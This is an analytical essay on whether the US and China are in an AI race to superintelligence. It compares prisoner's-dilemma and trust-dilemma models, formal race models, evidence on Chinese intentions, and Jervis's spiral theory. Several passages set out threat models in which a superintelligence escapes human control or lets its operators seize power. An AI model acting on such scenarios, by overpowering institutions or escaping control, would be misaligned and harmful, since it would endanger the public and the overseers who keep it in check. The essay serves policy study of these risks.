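### Who would run the winning country?

A system that could overpower China could also overpower Congress. Katzke and Futerman think that such a system would make it much easier for the few people in charge of it to stage a coup. They think a race would add to the danger because the builders would work quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

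The American army could already overpower Congress and never has, but an army consists of people who can refuse illegal orders. A superintelligence would protect a democracy in the same way only if its builders made it put the constitution above its operator's instructions, and builders in a hurry are unlikely to do that well.

Aschenbrenner cannot easily dismiss this, because American machines could be just as obedient as the machine soldiers he fears a dictator would command.

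He could reply that it is better to risk dictatorship at home than to accept it from abroad. Americans could also divide control of the system among the president, Congress and the courts, so that nobody could use it alone. After the Second World War, Congress moved control of atomic weapons from the army to a civilian commission. That is a hopeful example, but a superintelligence might be able to run a police force, which an atomic bomb can't do.

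This danger matters most to people who want to race in order to save democracy, and less to those who care only about keeping foreigners out. But Chinese leaders have reason to worry about it too, since whoever controlled a Chinese superintelligence might no longer need the Communist Party.

### Racing, or joining a race

Advocates of racing can make all three dangers seem smaller by claiming that AI will be less powerful. If superintelligence would give its owner a large advantage but not a decisive one, a rival would have less reason to start a war, and an uncontrolled system or a would-be dictator would be easier to stop. But coming second would also be less terrible, so there would be less reason to take risks to avoid it. Katzke and Futerman don't object to the United States keeping a general lead in technology, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

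Even if the advocate keeps the strong premise and concedes all three steps, the argument compares a race with a world in which nobody races. A government that is certain its rival will race can't choose that world. Staying out would spare it some of the danger, because it would have no project for the rival to bomb, but it would still have to live with whatever the rival built. Katzke and Futerman accept this, which is why they see the race as a problem of trust. So the premises, though a strong reason not to start a race, are a much weaker reason not to join one.

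## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

A government may race because it wants the prize, in which case it would race even if it knew that its rival was holding back. Or it may race only because it fears that its rival will. Both kinds of government behave the same way, but reassurance that the rival is holding back would stop only the one that is afraid.

Game theorists have a standard game for each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at the American research organization RAND devised in 1950, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too. So both inform, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

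The other game is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers his share of the stag, so he stays if he expects the other to stay. If he expects the other to leave, he goes after a hare, because otherwise he gets nothing.

An AI race between two countries has four possible outcomes. Each letter below stands for how good the outcome is for us.

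| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | R | S |
| We race | T | P |

In both games R is better than P, so each side would rather call off the race than run it. P is also better than S, so neither side wants to be the only one holding back. The games differ only in the first column of the table, where T is better than R in a prisoner's dilemma but worse than R in a trust dilemma.

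If T is better than R, an American president who became certain that China was holding back would still race. Trust would not help, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for racing, could. If R is better, that certainty would be enough for the president to hold back too.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma also matters for the racing argument, whose fourth premise is that the rival is racing or will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state doesn't need that premise, because racing serves it better whatever the rival does. Advocates who rely on the premise, and say they would gladly stop if China did, are describing a trust dilemma. Aschenbrenner mixes the two. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, he calls arms control unstable both because each side would have an incentive to break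 away and because each would fear that the other might. In a trust dilemma, each side may still fear that the other will break away, but a state that knows its rival has stopped has no incentive to do so itself.

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, because war, loss of control and a coup at home would threaten a country even if it were the only one racing.

### How much trust is enough?

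Even in a trust dilemma a state may have good reason to race, if it doubts the rival enough. Suppose the United States thinks there is a probability p that China is holding back. Holding back then has an expected value of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has an expected value of pT + (1 − p)P. If R is greater than T, holding back is better when

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A state loses R − T by racing against a rival that was holding back, and P − S by holding back against a rival that was racing. The larger P − S is relative to R − T, the more confident the state needs to be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same.

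Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for R, 2 for T, 1 for P and 0 for S. The threshold is then 1/(8 + 1), or 1/9, so a state should hold back if it sees even a 12% chance that its rival will. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair. Read in the usual way, with the row player first, it gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, and then holding back would always be best.)

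They chose those numbers only as an illustration, and their other example leads to a very different answer. It gives each state a 10% risk of disaster if it builds superintelligence alone, 55% if both build it, 100% if only the rival does, and none if neither does. Counting each percentage point of risk as a loss of 1, P − S is 45 and R − T is 10. The threshold is then 45/55, or about 82%, so a state that is 75% sure of its rival's restraint should still race.

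For any chance q of losing control, the threshold in that example is (1 − q)/(1 + q). It falls to 67% if q is 20%, and to about 11% only if q is 80%. The example treats domination by a rival as equally bad as losing control, and winning as no better than nobody building. Under those assumptions, the race is a trust dilemma at any risk above zero, but at realistic risks, escaping it takes a lot of trust.

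Katzke and Futerman argue that as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a mutual race, a country needs less confidence that its rival will hold back, so checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still work. That is true if mutual restraint gets better while the other outcomes stay the same. But when AI gets more dangerous, holding back alone gets worse along with a mutual race, because a country that holds back also suffers if its rival loses control. A more dangerous race therefore reduces the need for trust less than they suggest.

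### Four tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs as an advocate of racing would see them, then revise those payoffs in three steps. The last column adds the threshold from the formula.

| | R | T | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than he thinks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
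| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The numbers are meant to show only the order of preference, so the percentages shouldn't be given much weight. The order is enough to tell which game it is, but how much trust a state needs depends on the size of the gaps between the numbers.

The second row is still a prisoner's dilemma. Many warnings about AI races describe this situation, in which the race ends badly for both governments. Each government can agree completely with such a warning and still do better by racing, whatever the other does.

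In the third row, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct if a dominant strategy must always be better. But the two choices are equally good if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race, so this row alone doesn't support restraint.

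The fourth row is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R from 3 to 5 because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers of AI. But two countries that merely declined to race, without agreeing on safety rules or sharing research, would get fewer of those benefits. If they got none, they would still be in the third row. The payoffs in the fourth row give states a good reason to keep cooperating once they have started, but those payoffs partly depend on the cooperation they are supposed to make possible.

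There is a way to reach a trust dilemma without that assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the dangers of haste only from P, although a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and everyone would suffer. Suppose the second step took 1 from T and S as well. After the third step the payoffs would be 3, 2, 1 and −1, which make a trust dilemma with a threshold of 67%. (A lone racer can afford to be more careful, so perhaps the full subtraction is too much.)

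### The first model had no way to stop

Formal models of AI races go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in a journal in 2016). *Racing to the Precipice* describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

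A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are at full enmity, capability varies over the same range as safety, and nobody knows how capable either team is. In the model, each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, it is zero.

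The surprising result is that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know how capable each of them is, because teams that know the race is close cut more corners. But this result concerns information about ability, which gives closely matched rivals a reason to hurry. A state that learns its rival has stopped may instead have a reason to stop too.

In this model, somebody always builds the AI, and a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Later models replaced the sliding scale of safety levels with a choice between racing and holding back, and some allowed a disaster to be far worse than any defeat. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, these two changes make a trust dilemma possible.

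### How likely is loss of control, and how bad?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has the simplest of the later models. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each has an equal chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first has a probability q of losing control, in which case everyone loses D.

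Racing alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is worse than mutual restraint, which is worth 0, when q is greater than W/(W + D). If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race becomes a trust dilemma once the risk passes 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that AI is unlike nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, he wrote, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so nobody can retaliate afterwards. He concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, the threshold is 50% only if doom is no worse than victory is good, which is hard to believe if doom means human extinction. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more.

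Some people might value winning much more. One reader of the essay pointed out that, for a leader who expects superintelligence to cure aging, building it quickly could be the difference between dying and living more or less forever. Such a leader might face a prisoner's dilemma while their country faced a trust dilemma. The essay's author doubted that many government officials think this way, but granted that the heads of AI companies might.

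Ash still has a point about secrecy. If the other side builds in secret and keeps control, the side that held back has lost. This worry about S remains in a trust dilemma. In the essay's model the threshold is (1 − q)W/(qD), which is close to 100% when the risk is just high enough to make the race a trust dilemma. At that point a government would notice hardly any difference from a prisoner's dilemma.

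### How bad is it to lose?

Advocates of racing talk more about the horror of a rival's victory than about anything else, but as a footnote in the essay points out, no fear of defeat, however great, can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The difference between the two games is whether R is better than T. That depends on what happens when the rival holds back, and a rival that holds back can't win.

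The fear raises the amount of trust a state needs. The table applies the essay's model to a case in which losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. In the third column, defeat is as bad as victory is good, as the essay assumes. In the fourth, defeat is as bad as losing control.

| Chance of losing control | Game | Trust needed if defeat is moderately bad | Trust needed if defeat is as bad as losing control |
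|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 20% | Trust dilemma | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | Trust dilemma | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | Trust dilemma | 11% | 38% |

Two officials could therefore agree that the race is a trust dilemma and that the risk of losing control is 20%, and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back. The official who thinks Chinese domination would be moderately bad should favor restraint, while the one who thinks it would be as bad as extinction should favor racing.

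Losing the race might also be less bad than the extra danger of a second racer. S would then be better than P, so a state would do better to hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. If the state would still gain by racing while its rival held back, the game is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If it wouldn't, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this possibility open. They mention in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than an adversary's dominance, and they take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to.

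*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models where the borders between these cases might lie. A state can race or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state develops AI more slowly and never loses control of it. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

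Suppose the two states are equally capable and there is fairly little uncertainty about how far a small advantage would take them. Racing against a rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas give these results:

| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | What a state should do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
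| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Pause if it trusts the rival enough |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

In the middle range, the trust needed falls quickly as the cost rises. A state must be 79% confident that the rival will pause if the cost is 2, but only 20% confident if the cost is 5. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the first border from 1.6 to about 0.8, because cutting corners then gives a state less of an advantage.

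These figures make restraint look better than it is, because no real developer can be sure of keeping control just by going slowly. If pausing still left some risk, the case for it would be weaker. The paper concludes that there is limited room for a moratorium at present, but that this room is likely to grow.

### Does winning last?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), comes closest to the advocates' view, although its title is more definite than its result. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets A and the other gets B, and if either accelerated, both also lose c because of the danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates develops AGI with probability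 x, which is below one half.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100, finishing second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. If the loss from the danger is 20, both countries will accelerate. If the loss is 30, both can keep to the normal pace, provided each is at least 80% sure that the other will. In this model, that threshold is the gain divided by the loss, or 24/30.

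If the country that finishes second can soon catch up, so that second place is worth 80, the gain falls to 6, and even a loss of 20 from the danger makes this a trust dilemma, with a threshold of 30%. How long a lead lasts can therefore determine which game the countries are in. Similarly, the first border in the moratorium paper's model falls from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the loser gets 0.3 instead of 0.

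Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive or would last. Domination might require AI far ahead of the rival's, say at level 30 when the rival is at level 15, and a country only one level ahead might gain little. A country that is behind can also learn from the leader's systems or steal them. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined state.

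If AI systems began to improve themselves so quickly that a small lead became a huge one, the prize (A) would rise, but so would the danger (c), because such rapid progress would make the systems harder to control. The RAND model treats the prize and the danger as independent, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show which would grow faster.

Their model also treats holding back as developing AGI carefully, so the result applies to an agreement on pace and safety. The essay's model is about an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. Their model also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no danger by accelerating after its rival has. This makes following the rival look better than it probably is.

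### When the choice comes round again

Countries choose repeatedly whether to race. Two suspects who expect to be questioned every week might learn to keep quiet, because if one informs, the other can punish him the next week. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive and end the game. Until then, both countries benefit from the AI they already have.

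Restraint can then be stable even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and countries do better at the normal pace until it does. In the earlier case, where accelerating brought a gain of 24 and a loss of 20, a country will keep to the normal pace if doing so gains it at least 0.44 more per round and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50%, it must gain at least 4 more. An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seems distant but break down as it gets closer.

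Those extra earnings may not exist. A company that moves faster usually has better products to sell, so accelerating may well earn more in the meantime. In that case, the repeated game makes restraint harder unless countries can punish each other. Abraham and colleagues consider an agreement in which, if one country accelerates, both then accelerate permanently. This can work if AGI is still far off and both countries earn more under mutual restraint than in a mutual race. But a country can't punish acceleration it doesn't detect, and a cheater that gets AGI first may never be punished.

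Cooperation is harder to reach in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, whereas it helped in the earlier model. "Wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike also make it worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time. In both models, the countries have a better chance of cooperating when AI is dangerous enough.

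### The two sides may be in different games

The tables so far give both countries the same payoffs, which favors the symmetry objection, but real rivals are seldom so evenly matched. Suppose that, in the moratorium paper's model, one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy. The leader should pause, whatever the other does, once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.4. The country behind should keep racing against a paused leader until the harm exceeds about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Between those figures, the leader pauses and the other country races, an outcome the paper calls "subversion".

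Different beliefs about the risk have a similar effect. Suppose losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and the United States puts the risk of losing control at 20% while China puts it at 5%. In the essay's model, the United States is in a trust dilemma and China believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. China would race even if the United States proved that it was holding back. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could trust an agreement once each had shown that it was rational, but a rational state that thinks the danger is small would break it.

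The threshold formula also takes the rival's probability of holding back as given, although one country's racing may make the other more likely to race. A government can't work out that probability from its own payoffs. To estimate it, American officials need to know what Chinese officials think would happen if AI systems escaped control, and how much they would care about winning if the United States stopped. If Chinese officials underestimate the danger, sharing American evidence about the risks might be more useful than promising to hold back.

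## Is China racing, and does American racing make it race?

The racing argument's fourth premise is that the rival is racing or will race, and those are two different claims. Budgets, plans and official statements can show whether China is racing now. Whether it will race later depends partly on what the United States does, so Americans who race because they think China is bound to race may help cause it to do so.

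A country can want AGI and be good at building AI without racing. A chef who hopes to win a Michelin star one day isn't racing the restaurant next door, even if the food there is just as good.

### Who started the talk of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

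Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins its account in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began to mention China whenever they wanted something from Washington. Also in 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in its request for looser copyright rules.

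None of this shows that the story is false. People with a reason to exaggerate a threat may still be describing a real one, so what China is doing matters more than who talked about it first. The critics also aren't fully independent of one another. The Transformer article's author did the underlying research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too, so their agreement counts for less than it seems.

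### What the Chinese government is doing

China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices, mainly to help the economy and make up for an aging population. The country's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A government that sees AI this way will want it used everywhere, but has no particular reason to fear that a rival will get it first.

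The government also hasn't done what a crash program would require. It has made no concerted attempt to bring the country's computing power under central control, and Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the building of nuclear weapons. (They add that Washington hasn't raced consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.)

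The best evidence that China is racing is its Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which was a reasonable reading in 2017. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that this reading is no longer plausible, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. In April 2025, a scientist who works on AGI also briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

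Still, the plan says "explore", and AGI doesn't appear in its executive summary. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

That may be starting to change. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one American expert on Chinese AI policy called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But it may have been only the journal's own view, and the article didn't call for slowing down. The warning also isn't clearly reassuring, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has more reason to fear losing control of AI but also more reason to fear that somebody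 else will get there first.

### What Chinese companies are doing

The companies are much more openly ambitious. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, has had AGI as its long-term goal since its founding, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. It now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

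Wu may have meant what he said. Afra argues in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that he is a real believer, but the newsletter that republished the column called the stock market a better explanation, since Alibaba's shares had jumped. American executives have the same incentive to lift their share prices. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence. If so, many of them are trying to build AI as capable as a person, which is less frightening than the superintelligence in the racing argument.

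Local governments are involved too. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes projects in the city that expose AI to the whole range of real human activity in the hope that AGI will emerge. It treats these projects as part of "China's march to general AI". Many leading Chinese scientists likewise think AI will need a body and experience of the physical world to become truly general. They are working towards AGI, but by a route they expect to be slow.

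Spending and access to chips are less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Alibaba planned to spend about $50 billion on AI over three years, while American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centers. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, and Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing in other ways, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of the limits on what they can get. Chinese companies that spend less because they want something else aren't racing, but companies that spend less because the United States won't sell them the chips may be racing as fast as they can.

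China's models are better than its spending would suggest. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, report that China has been catching up quickly despite the restrictions, and quote the China scholar Samm Sacks, who calls the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". The Wire China describes how two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, shocked people who had thought Chinese companies weren't interested in the frontier.

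Qian explains how both observations could be true. Chinese companies do many of the things that Americans regard as steps towards superintelligence, but they don't describe them that way. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to the government's plans for using AI in the economy. Neither was necessarily hiding anything, because any software company would want to automate its coding.

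So searching Chinese documents for the word "superintelligence" will miss much of the evidence about capability, but the fourth premise is about intentions. The evidence as of late 2026 is that Chinese companies are close behind and want AGI, but that their government hasn't made beating the United States to it a national goal. No one has shown that China is already racing in the sense that the argument needs.

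### Do Chinese writers make the same argument?

The closest thing to a Chinese argument for racing is a complaint about American motives. In September 2026, when Americans were arguing about whether to slow AI down, Chinese experts claimed that even the camp in favor of slowing down wanted to keep the US ahead. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state report that draws on China's *Global Times*, summarizes both camps' goal as "containing China's AI development and preserving US technological hegemony".

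Like the Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay, this stops short of saying that China should take risks to get to superintelligence first. Some prominent Chinese figures think nearly the opposite. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems and leave the Americans to pursue AGI and its philosophical questions.

The Party controls the press, so officials could be arguing for racing in private even though no such argument appears in public. But a government that wanted to prepare its people for a great national effort would probably make the argument publicly.

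### A frightened rival or a greedy one

If China isn't racing yet, whether American racing would make it start depends on what kind of rival it is. The American political scientist Robert Jervis described two possibilities in 1976. In his spiral model, the rival is mainly afraid. The first state's new weapons and threats frighten the rival into arming, which the first state then takes as proof that the rival was hostile all along. In his deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. If the first state holds back, the rival concludes that nobody will stop it.

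The standard example of a spiral is the period before the First World War, and the standard example of failed deterrence is the appeasement of Hitler. The two models give opposite advice, and following the wrong one makes matters worse. A country should ease off if its rival is acting out of fear, but hold firm if the rival has learned to take advantage of retreat.

Jervis thought that hawks and doves usually disagree about the particular country they are dealing with, and seldom about human nature in general. A hawk can accept that threats frighten peaceful states while denying that China is a peaceful state.

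The history of American chip controls fits both models. Edemilson Paraná, a Brazilian sociologist, describes the spiral in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published by the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*. He argues that American restrictions make China try harder to become self-reliant, and that Chinese progress then persuades Washington to want stronger restrictions. Washington reacted somewhat like this in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to scrap the previous administration's AI rules. But a hawk can point out that China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI, five years before the broad controls of October 2022, so fear of the controls can't explain that ambition.

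The evidence that China isn't racing is also a problem for doves. American companies have been racing for years, and American politicians have talked loudly about it. If American racing makes China race, doves need to explain why it hasn't done so already.

One answer is that China doesn't have the chips. Another is that its leaders haven't believed superintelligence is possible, so they saw nothing to fear. The second answer implies that China could react suddenly. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was thankful in December 2025 that China didn't seem to be AGI-pilled, but worried about what would happen if that changed, because "the later you are to a thing, the higher the cost". A government that discovered the race when it was nearly over might do something desperate. If so, Americans who keep announcing that superintelligence will decide who rules the world are taking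 a strange risk, because their announcements could alert the Chinese leaders they most want to keep unaware.

### Can anyone tell defense from attack?

In 1978 Jervis added that two conditions determine how dangerous this kind of fear becomes. The first is whether offense has the advantage over defense. He suggested asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces, and whether it is better to strike or to wait once both sides are armed. The second condition is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. For example, a fortress can't be used to invade, but a tank can be used to defend a border or to cross it.

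| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Arms look alike | The most dangerous case, in which even peaceful states must threaten each other to be safe | States alarm each other, but both can be safe |
| Arms look different | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but attacking still pays | The safest case |

The second premise of the racing argument puts AI in the left-hand column, because a decisive strategic advantage is an advantage for offense so large that no defense works. Some analysts give reasons to expect such an advantage. For example, AI might invent new biological weapons faster than anyone can invent vaccines, or find the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles.

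*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organization RAND, contains the main reply. James Fearon argues in it that a country could protect its missiles with decoys and random movements, and that no attacker could test a first strike in the real world beforehand. But Karl Mueller, also in the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. In 1914, Europe's generals believed that the attacker had the advantage. They were wrong, because machine guns favored defenders, but the belief had already made each government afraid to wait.

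AI also does badly on the second condition. In another essay in the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A program that finds security holes in software can be used to fix them or exploit them. Even a defensive system such as a perfect missile shield would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI systems the way spies once counted bombers, or measure very well what they can do.

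That leaves AI in the most dangerous category, at least for people who accept the second premise. Vaynman and Volpe want to move it to a less dangerous one by having leading states and companies adopt common standards, such as separate hardware for military systems, so that outsiders could recognize those systems. This might work for drones, but it would work less well for superintelligence, because the same system could run both a hospital and an army.

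China's emphasis on factories and robots is a partial exception. A country that spreads its chips among thousands of businesses isn't using them all for one enormous training run, and outsiders can see some of the difference. But the coding tools those businesses want would also speed up AI research, so the difference is less reassuring than the one between a fortress and a tank.

### How much influence would be enough?

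*Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that an American bid for dominance may look like a good bet in isolation and a bad one after other countries react. The reaction has to be large enough to make it a bad bet.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give payoffs for a race in which winning may not bring domination. The United States gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only China races. With these payoffs, the United States does better by racing if it thinks China might race and its own choice doesn't affect China's.

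Now let *a* be the chance that China holds back if the United States holds back, and *b* the chance that China holds back if the United States races. Restraint is worth 3*a*, because the United States gets 3 if China follows and nothing if it doesn't. Racing is worth 3*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 2*b*. So restraint is better when

3*a* > 1 + 2*b*.

If China is easily frightened and easily reassured, *a* might be 0.7 and *b* 0.2. Restraint then scores higher than racing, 2.1 to 1.4. If American choices don't affect China's, and both chances are 0.5, racing scores higher, 2 to 1.5. If China is the greedy rival of the deterrence model, American restraint makes it more likely to race. With *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.5, racing again scores higher, 2 to 0.9.

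| Chance that China holds back if the U.S. races (*b*) | Chance needed if the U.S. holds back (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 33% |
| 20% | more than 47% |
| 50% | more than 67% |
| 80% | more than 87% |

The rule behind the table is that American restraint must prevent more than a third of the cases in which China would race if the United States raced. In the first example, China would race in 80% of cases if the United States raced and in 30% if it didn't, so restraint prevents five-eighths of the Chinese races, well over a third.

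A third is a lot to require, but the payoffs set a high value on racing alone, making it as good as mutual restraint. If the danger of losing control lowered that value from 3 to 2, restraint and racing would tie at 1.5 when both chances were 50%, and any good influence at all would make restraint the better choice.

Advocates of racing can also argue that a big enough American lead might convince China that it can't win and should give up, which would make *b* high. Companies do sometimes leave a market to a stronger competitor, but they can then make something else, and a state that believes its survival is at stake has no such alternative. China's rapid progress under the chip controls doesn't suggest that it is discouraged.

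An advocate who is sure that *b* is high has another problem. If China will probably hold back even while the United States races, the fourth premise is probably false, and the United States has hardly anyone to race against.

### Getting the rival wrong

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built about a thousand, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

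*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, reviews research on how misjudging a rival affects safety. A competitor who overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into caution. The paper gives the first atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The calculations made this look very unlikely, but some of the scientists still worried until the first test. The project went ahead so fast partly because nobody in Washington knew how far the Germans had got.

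More information doesn't always make a race safer. In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew how close the race was cut more corners. Emery and colleagues find that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with even the tiniest lead is certain to win. If luck matters more, knowing the rival's position usually makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart cut fewer corners, and even close rivals gain less from cutting them. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because each side then relies on the other to be careful.

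Better intelligence about China would therefore show Washington that Chinese models are close behind and that the Chinese government has no crash program. The first finding might make Washington hurry, especially if it thinks a small lead decides everything, while the second ought to calm it down. American politicians have heard far more about the first.

A false belief that a rival is racing can also become true, because acting on it can make the rival race. The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for such beliefs in 1948. His example was a healthy bank that fails because its customers hear a rumor that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that the story of an AI race could work the same way.

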